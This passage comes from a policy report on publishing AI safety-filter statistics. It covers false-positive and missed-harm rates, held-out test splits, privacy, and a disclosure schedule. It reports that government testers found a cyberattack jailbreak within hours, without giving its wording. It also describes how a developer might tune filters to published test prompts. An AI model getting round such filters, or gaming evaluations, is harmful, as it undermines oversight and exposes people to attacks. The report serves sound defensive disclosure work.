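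The UK's AI Security Institute has shown how a tester can disclose a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. In a statement that Anthropic printed in the Fable 5 card, the institute reported that its testers found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes use it for several steps of an automated attack, but not reliably for a whole long task. Readers learn how long the filter withstood testing and where it still worked, but not the wording of the jailbreak.

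### Test sets and sales targets

Published test prompts can end up in a classifier's training data, but outsiders can't check a test if the developer publishes none of its prompts. The exam tester chose to publish everything, listing files with the questions, the result for each one and the scripts. This makes the test easy to repeat, but also easy to train on.

A developer can split the set of prompts at random and publish only one part. Suppose it publishes 500 prompts and withholds another 500, and the filter later blocks 2% of the published prompts and 8% of the withheld ones. The gap is six percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3.3 to 8.7. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the most obvious other explanation is that the developer tuned the filter to the published prompts. The developer could also publish a hash of the withheld part to let an auditor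 confirm later that nobody had swapped the difficult prompts for easier ones. Combining a random split with a published hash is this report's suggestion, although testers have long kept some questions private for the same reason.

Publishing a false-positive rate could also weaken protection. Once customers can compare developers on this number, sales staff will want to lower it, and the quickest way is to loosen the filter. The missed-harm rate, measured on the same version of the filter, therefore has to appear next to the false-positive rate.

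Anthropic reports the two together for the cybersecurity filters in its September card. But the test was so easy that Fable 5.1's filters caught every harmful example, so a developer could loosen its filter for some time before the results got worse. The page therefore also needs a harder measure, such as how often an automated attacker succeeds. Results from a government tester would be better still, because the tester doesn't sell the product.

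The first developer to disclose that it blocks 3% of harmless chemistry questions may lose customers to a competitor that blocks 10% and publishes nothing. A common standard would remove this disadvantage. Anthropic has said it will work with the government and other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and that the resulting rules should eventually become law and apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models. Its proposals cover jailbreak severity and testing for dangerous capabilities. To add false-positive rates, the companies would have to agree on definitions, which would probably be harder than collecting the data.

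### Privacy and staff time

Estimating a false-positive rate requires reading users' requests, but a language model can do some of the reading. For the vulnerability tests in the September card, a language model graded traffic, and Anthropic aggregated the results using a method that it says preserves users' privacy. This reduces the need for employees to read individual conversations, though they should still check some of the model's labels, ideally on requests from users who have agreed to this.

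Publishing the resulting totals reveals little about any one person, as long as the groups are large. The main danger is that readers can compare reports. For example, a developer might report 40 blocked virology requests from a small country in May and two in June. Readers who know that the country's only virus laboratory canceled its account in between can guess that it sent about 38 of the May requests. Rounding the figures and omitting small groups prevents most such guesses. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to reduce false positives, so users have already given up most of the privacy that this kind of measurement requires. Publishing a few percentages would reduce their privacy very little further and would let them see what the retention had achieved.

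A more serious objection is that labeling old requests for a report takes specialists away from improving the classifier. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

The work is manageable if the developer doesn't do all of it every month. If two reviewers each label 400 blocked requests and spend five minutes on each request, the labeling takes about 67 hours, or less than two weeks of one person's time. Five filters would take about 333 hours, which would occupy roughly two full-time specialists if done monthly, but less than one if done quarterly. Software can count blocks and rerun the test prompts with very little effort. A sensible schedule would be to run the automatic counts every month, and to label new requests every quarter and after any large change to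 a filter.

Anthropic already has some of the most useful figures. It must have measured biology fallbacks before and after the update to announce that they had fallen by 85%. It must also have at least rough false-positive rates for each of its filters, because its help page ranks them by that rate. Publishing these figures would take an afternoon, plus time for legal review.

### Public figures and confidential data

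Anthropic has accepted that users should know about its filters. When it gave up the hidden safeguard, it told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why", in a statement quoted in LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*. Visibility could mean no more than a notice after each block. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, went further after Fable 5's return and complained that Anthropic blocks requests out of an "abundance of caution" without giving users any say in what "abundance" means. Publishing the rates at which filters refuse harmless requests wouldn't give users that say, but it would give them better evidence than their own experience when they argue that a particular filter is too strict.

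The US government is getting much fuller information. According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, President Trump signed an executive order the week before the launch that asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The order divides the testing among several security agencies, including the National Security Agency. Anthropic has offered its government partners early access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. It will also notify the government of serious jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the agencies can test them independently.

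Security agencies are the right audience for harmful prompts and detailed results on missed harm, but the arrangement does little for ordinary users. The agencies want to know what gets through a filter and have no particular reason to count the harmless requests it blocks, such as homework questions. Anthropic's offer also doesn't commit either side to publishing the results. After the government's testers examined the July classifier, the public got only Anthropic's brief summary of their verdict, with no numbers, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the extra false positives were worth accepting.

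Delayed publication falls between these two approaches. It suits jailbreaks, because a method is much less useful to attackers once the developer has fixed the filter. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July, scores techniques by how easily attackers could find them, with the lowest score for one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and the highest for one that is already public. By the same reasoning, publishing an unfixed jailbreak makes it more dangerous. Delay works poorly for false positives, because programmers need to know how strict a filter is while they are using it. If Anthropic had published the July classifier's error rate in October, customers would have learned about a filter that the company had probably changed by then.

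The division below is also this reference's own recommendation.

| Information | Who should get it, and when |
|---|---|
| Block rates and false-positive rates by broad subject | The public, every quarter and after large changes |
| Overall missed-harm rate | The public, on the same dates |
| Missed-harm rates by language, technique or narrow topic | Government testers immediately; the public after a fix |
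| Working jailbreaks | Government testers immediately; a general description for the public after a fix |
| Thresholds, harmful test prompts and held-back harmless prompts | Auditors and government testers only |
| Samples of blocked requests, with names removed | Auditors only, under a duty of confidentiality |

If a developer discovers that its biology filter has suddenly started missing half of all harmful requests, even the overall missed-harm rate may be too sensitive to publish right away, and the developer should fix the filter first. A fixed limit on the delay, such as 30 days, would stop it from using this exception to hide a weakness indefinitely.

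Auditors could also make the public figures more believable. An auditor who relabels 100 of the 400 sampled requests would soon notice if the developer had labeled too many harmless requests as harmful, which would make its false-positive rate look lower. The developer normally deletes requests after 30 days, so it would have to keep the sample longer, tell users that it does so, and delete the sample after the audit.
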